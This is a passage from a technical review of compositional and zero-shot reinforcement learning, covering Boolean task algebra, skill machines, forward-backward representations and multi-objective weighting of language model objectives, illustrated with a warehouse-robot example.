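Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the combined rewards differently. For "or", the reward at each step is the higher of the two tasks' rewards, and for "and" it is the lower. For "not", they add the highest and lowest rewards that any task gives at that step, then subtract the original reward. A bay that gave a reward of 8 now gives 8 + 0 − 8 = 0, and a bay that gave 0 now gives 8, but the reward for a move is still −1.

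The robot can't solve these new tasks with its ordinary values alone. From where it stands, the "top" task is worth 6 because the top-right bay is close, and the "left" task is worth 2 because the bottom-left bay is slightly closer than the top-left one. Neither number contains information about the top-left bay.

The agent therefore learns an *extended value function*, Q(s, g, a), which is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then heads for goal g. While learning about one goal, it gets a very large penalty for ending its run at another (72 points would be enough on this grid), so it learns a route to every bay, including those that are wrong for its current task. The table shows the robot's values for the best first move towards each bay.

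| Task | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | **6** | −6 | −1 |
| Left | 1 | −2 | **2** | −1 |
| Every bay wanted | 1 | 6 | 2 | **7** |
| No bay wanted | −7 | −2 | −6 | **−1** |
| Top or left: the higher value | 1 | **6** | 2 | −1 |
| Top and left: the lower value | **1** | −2 | −6 | −1 |
| Not top: every + none − top | −7 | −2 | 2 | **7** |

In each row, the robot picks the bay with the highest value and follows its stored route there. For "top and left" it goes to the top-left bay, and for "not top" it goes to the bottom-right one. It can also chain the operations. For example, "top or left, but not both" gives −7, 6, 2 and −1, so the robot goes to the top-right bay.

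The arithmetic is exact because the best route to a bay is the same in every task, and only the payment at the end differs. The higher of two values is therefore the cost of the route plus the higher of the two payments. The proof assumes that:

- all tasks share the same states, actions and transitions,
- actions have no random outcomes, and
- the tasks' rewards differ only where a run ends.

If the final rewards also take only two values, the tasks obey all the usual laws of logic. For example, no bay satisfies "top and not top".

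The third assumption rules out most of the changes considered so far. The robot uses energy and damages the floor along the way, so if scratches start to affect the reward, the shortest route to a bay may no longer be the best one, and the robot has stored no other route.

### Sixteen tasks from two

The robot can express all 16 possible sets of wanted bays in terms of top and left. In general, K base tasks can produce up to 2 to the power of 2ᴷ combined tasks. Designers can give each goal a binary label and create one base task for each digit, so the number of base tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. In a gridworld with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report needing seven base tasks, although their formula gives six. An earlier method that supported only "or" needed 40 base tasks.

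Each base task takes longer to learn because the agent has to learn about every goal. In the experiments, this multiplied the experience needed by a constant factor, so the method is worthwhile only for an agent that will face many combinations of tasks.

They also tested the algebra in a video game that the agent saw as 84 by 84 pixel images. The game contained six objects, each a square or a circle in one of three colours. After training the agent to collect blue objects and to collect squares, they combined the two value functions. Without further learning, the agent could then collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything blue or square but not both.

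Other experiments deliberately broke the assumptions. Those in a four-room gridworld added rewards along the way, let different tasks end in different places, and made the agent sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Most of the 16 combined policies were still optimal or very close to it. In the video game, combining tasks also worked when the objects moved between runs and a run ended as soon as the agent touched an object it wanted. However, the rewards added in the gridworld were small bonuses for being near a goal, which mostly encouraged the same behavior as the final reward. A penalty for damaging the floor, for example, would be a harder test because it can make the agent prefer a different route.

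### World value functions

In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) develop the extended value function into a type of general value function. Every state where the agent has seen a run end becomes a goal, so designers do not have to choose the goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, the agent learns to reach every goal it can.

They also prove that one such function is enough to solve any task with new final rewards, even one that no logical formula describes. The agent only has to subtract the old final reward from each value and add the new one. If the reward at the top-left bay rises from 8 to 20 points, the bay's value to the robot changes from 1 to 1 − 8 + 20 = 13. If the agent doesn't know the new rewards, it can estimate them from examples.

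In their experiment, every square of the four rooms was a possible goal. The agent learned to reach the middle of either of two rooms. Once it had the new rewards, it could immediately go to the nearest hallway, or to the bottom of the grid. It also learned faster than an ordinary Q-learning agent, whereas extended values were slower to learn in the 2020 experiments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest that their agent explored better because it chose a goal at the start of each run and headed for it.

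### Adding order and memory with reward machines

The algebra describes where a run should end, but not what should happen before that. To follow an instruction such as "pick up a parcel, then unload at the top-left bay, and never drive over wet paint", the robot needs to remember what it has already done. In 2018, Icarte and colleagues introduced the *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that provides this memory.

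Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, define a reward machine as a finite set of stages, a starting stage, a rule for moving between stages when certain events happen, and a reward for each of these moves. In their version, completing the task earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The instruction about the parcel becomes:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
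| Empty | Picks up a parcel | Loaded | 0 |
| Loaded | Reaches the top-left bay | Done | 1 |
| Empty or loaded | Drives over wet paint | Failed | 0 |

The agent chooses actions based on both its surroundings and the current stage, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning can learn the task.

The designers can now change the task by editing the table. To have the robot weigh each parcel before delivering it, they would add a stage between "empty" and "loaded". A Q-learning agent would then have to learn what to do in the new stage. A *skill machine* avoids this by keeping the agent's skills separate from the stages that use them.

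The agent first learns one skill, a world value function, for each event. When it receives a new reward machine, it calculates the most valuable next event from each stage. It needs only the table for this, so it doesn't have to drive. The agent then combines its skills with "and" and "not" to cause that event without causing any event that leads to failure.

To avoid something along the way, the agent needs extra memory. A robot that combined "at the top-left bay" with "not on wet paint" would only avoid ending its run on paint, and might drive through some on the way. Each skill therefore also records whether the agent has broken a constraint since it started. Reaching the bay with clean wheels and reaching it with painted ones then count as different goals, and the agent can use the algebra to choose between them.

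This limits which edits the designers can make without further training. They can reorder, repeat or forbid events that the robot already tracks, but if it has never tracked wet paint, it has to learn a new skill. Its existing skills would presumably need retraining too, because a new constraint changes what each of them has to record.

### Skill machines with and without further learning

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the combined skills always complete the task, as long as the skills are exact, actions have no random outcomes, and the agent can cause every required combination of events from any state. The proof does not guarantee the shortest route, because the agent optimises each stage separately. For example, it may collect coffee from the nearest machine even when a slightly more distant one is on the way to the office.

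In a test in a gridworld office, an agent spent 100,000 steps learning 11 skills and then used them for four tasks. The simplest was to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. In the hardest, the agent had to deliver mail until there was none left, deliver coffee while there were people in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking any decorations. With no further learning, the skill machines performed close to optimally. Ordinary Q-learning struggled to learn to deliver both coffee and mail, and had not learned the hardest task at all after 400,000 steps.

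The agent can also use its combined skills as a starting point for Q-learning. As it explores, it acts on either its new estimates or those of the combined skills, whichever are higher after scaling. Agents that did this started with much higher rewards than agents using any other method tested, reached their final performance sooner, and became optimal where the combined skills alone were not.

Results were less reliable when the agent had to learn its skills from images. In a game with coloured shapes, the combined policies came close to the optimal return on average over 100 runs. But on the two hardest tasks, including collecting anything blue or square but never a blue square, small errors in several skills sometimes combined to make the agent fail. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also demonstrated skill machines on a simulated robot with continuous movement, but reported only example routes,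 not success rates.

### Combining rewards that arrive along the way

When tasks differ in rewards that arrive during a run, no simple formula gives the exact values of every combination. Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) introduced an early approximation of "and" that averages the values of *entropy-regularised* agents, which earn a bonus for acting randomly, as in soft actor-critic. These agents choose each action with a probability that depends on its value, so after averaging, an action is likely only if both original policies favour it.

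Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, show that the averaged values are too high whenever the two policies would later disagree. Each value assumes that its own policy will stay in control, as the separate learners' values did in the warehouse. If b is the weight on the first task's reward and 1 − b the weight on the second's, the correct value is

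Q = bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C

where C measures how much the two policies will disagree from the next step onwards. If they always agree, C is zero. Suppose instead that one policy turns left nine times out of ten and the other turns right nine times out of ten. With equal weights, their disagreement on the next step alone then adds about 0.51γα to C, where α is the size of the bonus for randomness.

The agent can learn C from the experience it gathered on the two original tasks, without practising the combined one. If it learns C in advance for all values of b, it can act on any new pair of weights immediately. However, C becomes much harder to estimate for three or more tasks.

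Hunt and colleagues compared this *divergence correction* with plain averaging and with generalised policy improvement (GPI), which picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy. In a small gridworld, averaging worked well when the tasks were compatible, such as going left and going up. When one task was to go left and the other to go right, the averaged policy didn't move consistently in either direction, and GPI did better.

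In the most difficult case, each task had its own kind of target worth 1 point, and a third kind was worth 0.75 in both tasks. With the tasks weighted equally, the third kind was the best, at 0.75 against 0.5 for the others, but neither original policy preferred it. Averaging and GPI both performed poorly, while the corrected values led to the right target. The correction also did best in a version of this test with a simulated robot arm. With a simulated four-legged robot, GPI also reached the best target almost every time, so the correction was not always necessary.

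*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) gives limits on the new task's values rather than exact values. The limits hold for random outcomes and any rewards, as long as all the tasks share the same environment and discount.

| Combination | What the old values guarantee |
|---|---|
| Or (the higher reward at each step) | The new value is at least the higher old value |
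| And (the lower reward at each step) | The new value is at most the lower old value |
| Not (the reward with its sign reversed) | The new value is at least minus the old value |

The limit for "or" holds because a policy for either task earns at least as much from the combined reward as from its own task's reward. The limit for "and" holds because no policy earns more from the combined reward than from either task's reward.

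An agent can act as if these limits were the new values. Adamczyk and colleagues prove a bound on how much it can lose by doing so, and the bound is small when the upper and lower limits are close. But the table gives only one limit for each combination, and the agent must learn an additional value function to find the other.

The limits can also help an agent learn a new task faster. If an action was worth 6 in one task and 4 in another, it can be worth at most 4 when the agent has to satisfy both. An agent that estimates 5 while learning the combined task can lower its estimate to 4 at once. Adamczyk and colleagues found that agents learned new tasks more efficiently with this correction. They also extended the limits to cases where the old values are slightly wrong.

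### When the base skills are imperfect

The exact results assume that the agent has learned its base tasks perfectly. But designers usually stop training once the agent behaves well, when its values may still be wrong in states it rarely visits. Esterhuysen (2025), in *Learning Operators with NEAT for Boolean Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent combining such values can get stuck or go back and forth between two states, even if it performs each base task well.

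Esterhuysen replaced the fixed rules, such as taking the lower value for "and", with small neural networks. Each network takes the old values as inputs and returns a combined value. NEAT, an algorithm that imitates evolution, produced the networks by repeatedly changing and recombining those that earned the most reward on the combined tasks.

In a four-room gridworld, the fixed and learned rules for "and" did equally well once the agent had learned its base tasks. The learned rules did better when the agent had received between 45% and 90% of the training it needed. In one example, at 60% of that training, the agent got stuck in 12 squares with the fixed rule and in 3 with a learned one. The learned rules had a larger advantage for "not", but for "or" they made no significant difference until Esterhuysen tested them on a bigger grid with 12 goals.

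Esterhuysen also found that the learned rule for "and" did better when 5% to 25% of moves went in the wrong direction, even when the base values were optimal. This qualifies the 2020 finding that slipping hardly mattered. A much larger penalty for mistakes may explain part of the difference, since Esterhuysen's agent lost 15 points for stopping at the wrong goal.

Esterhuysen also tested rewards that make the base tasks learnable but not their combinations. The warehouse robot would have this problem if a correct delivery earned 5 points instead of 8. For "top and left", the distant top-left bay would then be worth 5 − 7 = −2 and the nearby bottom-right bay −1, so the robot would unload at the wrong bay. The learned rules succeeded more often in such cases because Esterhuysen selected them for reaching the right goal rather than for earning reward. But the fixed rule calculated the combined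 reward's value correctly, and an agent trained on that reward from scratch would make the same choice. A larger reward for correct deliveries would be a simpler solution.

In the video game that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used in 2020, with half-trained base skills, the learned rule clearly beat the fixed one for "and", but not significantly for "or" or "not". Esterhuysen had also evolved a rule for "and" in the gridworld, and it beat the fixed rule in the game without any changes. This suggests that designers could save computation by evolving a rule in a small environment and reusing it in a larger one.

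Even in the gridworld, however, the search took far more runs than learning a base task, which the agent did in at most about 2,500. Esterhuysen ran the search for 3,000 generations, starting with 300 networks and testing each one on 25 runs, which is about 22 million runs if the population stayed the same size. Some of the networks also performed badly. Esterhuysen acknowledges that if designers need only a few combinations, it may be better to train the agent directly on each one.

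## Can one training run without rewards prepare an agent for any reward?

Most of the methods so far need someone to choose in advance what the agent will learn about, such as reward components, goals or base tasks. If nobody chose floor damage, the warehouse robot still has to learn about it when scratches start to matter. The agent can instead learn about its environment without a reward and be given one afterwards. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, it then has to act well on that reward immediately.

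Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that preparing an agent for any reward is easy with unlimited computation. The agent could list every possible reward, up to some precision, and learn the best policy for each. A practical method has to use what the tasks have in common. For example, a robot that can get from the dock to the lift, and from the lift to a loading bay, has already learned much of what it needs to get from the dock to the bay.

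### Predicting visits instead of rewards

The *successor measure* of a policy describes where the policy leads. For each action the agent could take now, it gives the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each number by the reward for that combination and adding the results gives the policy's value:

Q(s, a) = sum over all s′ and a′ of M(s, a, s′, a′) × r(s′, a′)

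Successor features do this only for rewards built from a chosen list of features, while a successor measure works for any reward that depends on states and actions. Suppose the robot has never measured floor damage, but has learned that its old plan leads to one long move and one careful move. Once the designers tell it that a careful move does 4 units of damage and a long move does none, it can calculate that the plan does 4 units in total.

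However, a successor measure describes only one policy, and a large environment has too many combinations to store. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced *forward-backward representations* (FB) to deal with both problems.

### Forward-backward representations

An FB agent learns two functions, each of which returns a list of d numbers. F(s, a, z) takes the current state, an action and a *task vector* z, which stands for a reward. B(s′, a′) takes a state and action that the agent might reach later. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes F as a summary of the agent's expected future and B as a summary of the possible routes to a state. The agent learns them so that

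M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) × ρ(s′, a′)

where ρ is how often s′ and a′ occur together in the training data. M is the successor measure of the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Each task vector therefore has its own policy, and F predicts where that policy leads.

Training needs only a record of moves. For each move, the agent picks a random z and an unrelated state from the record. It predicts its future visits to that state, once from where the move started and once from where it ended. It then adjusts the first prediction to agree with the second, as in other temporal-difference learning.

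When the designers choose a reward r, the agent averages over recorded states and actions to get

z = average of r(s, a)B(s, a)

and follows the policy for that z. This also meets a strict standard proposed in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, that the cost of finding a policy should not grow with the number of policies the agent has learned. Generalised policy improvement fails this standard because it checks every policy in its library.

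Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B reproduce the successor measure exactly for every z, the chosen policy is optimal for any bounded reward. Multiplying the successor measure by the reward gives the value of the policy for z, which equals F(s, a, z) · z. The policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, so it already chooses the best action according to its own values. Policy improvement therefore can't change it, which means it is optimal.

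The guarantee weakens gradually as F and B become less accurate. If F · B differs from M/ρ by at most ε on average, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.3, compared with a maximum return of 10.

In the warehouse, B can have one entry for each of the four actions. Apart from a scale factor, z is then the list of rewards for those actions, and F is the number of times the robot will take each one.

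| Reward | Short | Long | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 7 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Energy | −4 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Parcels and energy, each with weight 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

When z is the last row, the robot drives carefully at junction 2, so F for a long move is (0, 1, 1, 0) and the move is worth 5. If the designers withdraw energy, z becomes the first row. The policy for this z drives fast, so F for a long move is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the move is worth 9. The robot switches to the best plan immediately, whereas it chose the short route when it used the component values of its old policy.

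### Task vectors add up, but policies don't

The task vector is an average of rewards, so the vector for a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their individual vectors. The designers can therefore add or remove a reward term without changing the networks. They remove the energy term by leaving out its vector. To add a term for floor damage, they label a sample of recorded states with the damage done there, calculate a vector from the labels and add it to the others.

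The policies for parcels and energy can't be added this way, because one drives fast and the other carefully, and adding their values would again overrate the long route. FB avoids this error because F takes the combined task vector as an input and evaluates a single policy for the combined task.

Touati and Ollivier tried this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man. They added two goals' vectors to send the agent to the nearer goal, and subtracted a multiple of forbidden places' vectors to keep it away from those places. The agent managed both, although they showed only example routes. When they measured success at reaching single goals, FB matched agents trained specifically for reaching goals, provided d was large enough.

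### How close does it come to training on the reward?

Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison, using 13 tasks in a maze and on three simulated robots. Each agent learned from recorded moves without rewards. For the robot tasks, it then received the rewards of 10,000 states. As a baseline, they trained TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on the same records with each task's rewards included. FB averaged 81% of TD3's score. The next best method, successor features built from a description of which states lie close together, averaged 74%. Several other ways of learning features gave erratic results.

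Researchers call agents with this kind of broad pretraining *behavioural foundation models*. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained one called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body. Unguided exploration rarely produces useful experience with such a body, so they also used 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. They turned each recording into a task vector by averaging B over its states. Another network learned to distinguish the recorded states from those the agent reached when given the same vector. The agent received a bonus for reaching states that this network classified as recorded.

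They then tested the model on 45 rewards for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. It averaged 61% of the score of TD3, which they trained from scratch for each reward. A version with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million reached 72%. The smaller model took about 12 seconds to label states with the new reward, calculate z and complete a run. A planner with a perfect model of the simulation scored higher but took at least half an hour per run.

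Part of the gap between Meta Motivo and TD3 may not matter to users. Fifty people who compared videos of the two judged that both models completed the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. Because of its bonus for human-like movement, however, Meta Motivo no longer pursues only the reward its designers specify, whatever weights they choose. It also had trouble with tasks unlike the recordings, such as moving on the ground.

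### Too few numbers for every reward

The optimality theorem requires an exact match. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines when one can exist. In a finite environment, d must be at least the number of states times the number of actions. If states or actions are continuous, no finite d is enough. With any smaller d, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount.

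Fewer numbers may still be enough for the rewards that designers care about. In an example from Touati and colleagues, an agent moves around a ring of places. Two features, the sine and cosine of its position, are enough for it to reach any chosen place optimally, even with 100 places. But if the reward alternates between 1 and −1 from one place to the next, its average product with each feature is zero, so z is zero too and the agent acts as if there were no reward.

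Touati and Ollivier expect FB to capture broad patterns first and blur local details. With d = 25 in one of their mazes, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. FB could blur out a narrow strip of delicate floor in the same way.

One remedy is to increase d. Another is to give B only the information that future rewards will depend on. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave B the player's position and F the whole screen. The agent could then represent any reward based on position, including ones that are not weighted sums of the coordinates. But the designers have to guess correctly what future rewards will depend on. For example, a robot whose B receives only its position can't represent a reward for keeping its battery charged.

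Zheng and colleagues identify a second problem. F determines each policy, and the policy determines what F should predict, so the target keeps changing as F learns. The usual proof of convergence fails, and nobody has found another. In a test with three states and three actions, FB still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps.

Their alternative, *one-step FB*, learns the successor measure of only the policy that produced the data. F no longer depends on z, so its target stays fixed, and in the same small test it matched its target almost perfectly within 40,000 steps. The agent still calculates z from the new reward and takes the action with the highest F · z.

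But one-step FB performs only one round of policy improvement. Suppose the warehouse records contain nine careful trips for every fast one. The long route then averages 6.3 parcels, so when energy stops counting, the robot takes the short route and earns 7. If the records contained equal numbers of careful and fast trips, the long route would average 7.5, so the robot would take it and find the plan worth 9. The agent's behaviour on a new reward therefore depends partly on how often each behaviour appears in its old data.

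Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods and five others on 46 tasks in ten domains. They programmed every method themselves because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks. The table gives average scores in six of the domains.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
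| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

Zheng and colleagues report that one-step FB improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average, and elsewhere they put its average advantage over FB at a factor of 1.4. It was the best or within 5% of the best in five of the ten domains, with the largest gains on the cheetah and the four-legged robot. Both versions of FB almost always failed to move the cube, while a method that learns distances between states did much better. They suspect that tasks with a reward at a single goal are hard for one-step FB because z then depends on B at only one state.

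### Which tasks should the agent practise?

Increasing d can make training harder. FB and similar methods train the agent on random task vectors z, usually drawn evenly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of this training is wasted. A policy's return is the dot product of z with the total features the policy collects. The laws of physics restrict those totals to a small part of the space, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any small part. Every policy then gets nearly the same return, so the agent learns little about which is best.

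They prove that the variance in returns between policies is, on average, the total variance in the policies' features divided by d, the number of feature dimensions. If increasing d from 50 to 1,000 adds no new differences between policies, the variance in returns falls to one-twentieth of what it was.

To fix this, they take practice tasks from the data. They cut random stretches out of the recorded runs, add up the discounted features in each, and use the direction of the total as a task vector. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw new ones from it. On three simulated robots, this beat the usual sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and matched it in the other two, with an average improvement of 20%. With 750 or 1,000 dimensions, agents trained in the usual way almost completely failed on two of the robots, while agents trained on tasks from the data remained fairly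 stable. Adding random tasks back in generally made the results worse.

However, the agent gets less practice at behaviour that is rare in its data. If few recorded trips were fast, the warehouse robot will seldom practise tasks that call for fast driving. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their test tasks were ordinary movements such as walking and jumping, which favour practice on realistic behaviour.

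Preparing an agent for any reward is difficult mainly because nobody knows its future tasks. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that an agent can maximise its expected zero-shot performance directly if its designers assume a probability distribution over those tasks. For some distributions, though, the best features are unexpectedly narrow.

### When the data leave things out

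FB must predict what happens after the actions its policies would choose, even if those actions never appear in the data. If the warehouse records contain no fast trips, FB's predictions for fast driving are guesses, and errors in them can also distort B.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, avoid this when learning features. Their network turns each state into a list of features and learns, without using a policy, to predict the features of the next few states from the actions in the data. On its own, this training made the features of different states more alike, which reduces the range of rewards they can express. Jajoo and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that keeps the features distinct, then froze the features and trained policies on them.

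On standard tasks with varied data, this simpler method was competitive with FB, though each did much better on some tasks. FB scored 977 against 493 at making a walker flip, while the simpler method scored 733 against 567 at making a four-legged robot jump. The two were also close on the 45 humanoid tasks. The simpler method beat all its competitors on five of six narrower datasets. Every method in that test also had a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, which reduces the harm from bad guesses.

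An agent may learn more from experience it collects during training than from a large fixed dataset. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline version of FB on all 30 million moves that their humanoid agent had collected, and it did substantially worse than the agent that had learned while collecting them.

An agent's sensors also limit the rewards it can represent. Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so no task vector can represent walking to a door or picking up a box. When one observation is not enough, designers can supply several. Touati and Ollivier's Ms. Pac-Man agent received four screens from successive moments, which show how the ghosts are moving. Touati and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to using images or longer histories, but they note that large problems will probably require some assumptions about future tasks.

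A task vector also represents a reward that adds up move by move, so limits on each run and other non-linear goals can again require running totals in the robot's state. The designers would have to include these totals before pretraining, since F and B can't take a new input afterwards. Pretraining also fixes the discount, so changing how much the robot values later rewards would require more training.

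### Fine-tune or start again?

If the first policy isn't good enough, the agent can practise on the new reward. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues tested this in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), using 64 tasks and four kinds of pretrained model, including Meta Motivo. They kept the policy network frozen and searched for a better task vector, so they had only a few hundred numbers to adjust instead of the network's millions of parameters.

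One of their methods, LoLA, tries several vectors close to the current one, starting from the same state each time, and moves towards those that collect more reward. After 20 episodes, returns rose by about 10% on the simpler robots and 40% on the humanoid, so the pretrained models had already learned better policies than the formula for z had selected. Further tests suggested that much of the shortfall came from the approximate reward, because searching with the true reward consistently gave better results than searching with the version the features could express.

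LoLA improved steadily, but it has to reset the simulation to earlier states, which is rarely possible with a real robot. The other method, ReLA, does not need these resets. It learns a small correction to the predicted values for the part of the reward that z leaves out, and then adjusts z. It reached similar returns on the simpler robots after 300 episodes, but its performance sometimes dropped before it improved.

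Updating the whole policy network was riskier. Returns fell at first, and the humanoid agent lost its abilities within a few steps and did not recover quickly. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the problem. But Zheng and colleagues found that policies from one-step FB were an efficient starting point for ordinary fine-tuning, so the risk probably depends on the model and the task.

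Training from scratch gave the highest returns on the humanoid. TD3, which needed a new training run for each of the 45 rewards, averaged 250, against 152 for the smaller version of Meta Motivo, which was pretrained once. A 40% improvement would raise Meta Motivo's average to about 212, but this is a rough estimate that combines results from two separate studies. If designers change the reward every week, searching for a better z for a few dozen episodes would take far less computation than a new run each time, though a full run may well be worth it for a reward that will stay the same for years.

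## Can a language model's objectives be reweighted, added or removed?

Developers of language models face a similar problem to the warehouse designers. They fine-tune a chatbot on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, which builds one compromise between them into the finished model. If some users want shorter or more cautious answers, the developers can train the model again, or they can use a method that keeps the objectives separate until the model writes its reply.

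A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers often simplify this by treating the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action. Rewards come from *reward models*, networks trained to score replies as people would, or from programs that check, for instance, whether the answer to a sum is correct.

### A weighted sum with a penalty for drift

A model trained only to maximise such scores can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, write the standard objective as

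expected value of (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the new model, π₀ is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

The best model for this objective has a simple form. Let R(y) be the weighted sum of the rewards for reply y, and define

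π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Now suppose the developers train a separate model on each objective, with the same reference model and the same β. Model k then gives reply y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(Rₖ(y)/β). Raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

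π₀(y)^(w₁ + … + wₘ) × exp(R(y)/β)

If the weights add up to 1, this is the optimum, apart from the scale factor. The developers can therefore combine the single-objective models into the best model for any such weights without further training.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies that are equally likely under the reference model. The first has rewards of 1 and 0 on the two objectives, the second has rewards of 0 and 2, and β is 1.

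| Model | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% |
| Trained on the first objective only | 73% | 27% |
| Trained on the second objective only | 12% | 88% |
| Equal weights (0.5, 0.5) | 38% | 62% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The square root of 0.73 × 0.12 is about 0.30, the square root of 0.27 × 0.88 is about 0.49, and 0.30 is 38% of the sum of these two roots.

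If the developers remove the second objective and raise the first weight from 0.5 to 1, the first reply's probability rises to 73%. If they leave the weight at 0.5, the penalty for drift is larger relative to the reward, and the first reply's probability is only 62%. To add an objective, they need to train one new model on that objective alone.

### Why combining token by token is only approximate

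The rule applies to whole replies, but a language model has too many possible replies to list, so in practice developers apply the product to the next-token probabilities, choose a token, and repeat.

Combining models token by token can give a different answer from combining their probabilities for whole replies. Suppose two single-objective models each start half their replies with "Yes" and half with "No". After "No" they continue identically. After "Yes", one model adds a joke 98% of the time and a warning 2% of the time, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the token-by-token method starts with "Yes" half the time. For whole replies, equal weights mean taking the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities. This gives √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07 for "Yes" with a joke, 0.07 for "Yes" with a warning, and 0.5 for "No". The correct probability of starting with "Yes"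 is 0.14/0.64, or 22%.

The token-by-token method scores "Yes" too highly because it leaves out how much the models' predictions will differ afterwards. Hunt and colleagues' divergence correction adds the same term for combined robot policies. Calculating it for a language model would require summing over every possible continuation.

### Ways to change the weights after training

The simplest approach is to train a new model for each set of objective weights. The alternatives differ in what they need when the objectives change.

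| Method | To reweight | To add an objective | To withdraw one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each set of weights | Train again | Train again | Train again |
| One model that takes the weights as input | Change the input | Train again | Set its weight to zero |
| Merged parameters | Merge again | Train one more model | Leave its model out |
| Decoding with several models | Change the exponents | Train one more model | Leave its model out |
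| Decoding with several prompts | Change the exponents | Write a description | Delete the description |
| Small portfolio of models | Switch models | Build a new portfolio | Switch models |

A language model can take the weights of its objectives as input, as a conditioned network does. *Rewards-in-Context*, for example, puts the objectives and their weights in the prompt during fine-tuning.

*Rewarded soups* merges models by averaging their parameters in proportion to the objectives' weights. This produces a single model that generates text as fast as any other of its size. But averaging parameters only approximates multiplying the models' probabilities, because a network's output is not a simple sum of the effects of its parameters. The formula for the optimum therefore does not guarantee that the merged model is the best one for the chosen objective weights. The approximation should be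 better when fine-tuning has changed the models only slightly.

*Multi-objective decoding* (MOD) runs all the single-objective models at once and combines their token probabilities. Other decoding methods use one frozen language model, with a token-level reward model for each objective. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats each objective as a player in a game. For every candidate token, each player chooses how much to raise the token's score, up to its reward model's score times the user's weight. A player's utility rises as tokens with high rewards become more likely, and falls with the influence it uses. The players' contributions are added together, whereas only one of the cat-feeding robot's policies could win control in each round.

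Chen and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium. The token probabilities at that equilibrium maximise the user's weighted reward minus two penalties, one for drifting from the original model and one for making any token much less likely than before. Both penalties are proportional to the number of players, so adding an objective also holds the model closer to its original behaviour and weakens the influence of the existing objectives. In their experiments, the method did better than other decoding methods.

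### Decoding without reward models

A new objective may have no reward model. Luo and colleagues designed MATO for this situation, and it needs only a description of each objective, such as "use concise language". The system compares the frozen model's token probabilities with and without the description in the prompt. If the description makes a token more likely, the token gets a positive reward for that objective:

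reward = β × log(probability with the description/probability without it)

MATO also changes the weights as the model writes. It adds up the rewards each objective has received so far and sets

new weight ∝ original weight × exp(−reward so far/τ)

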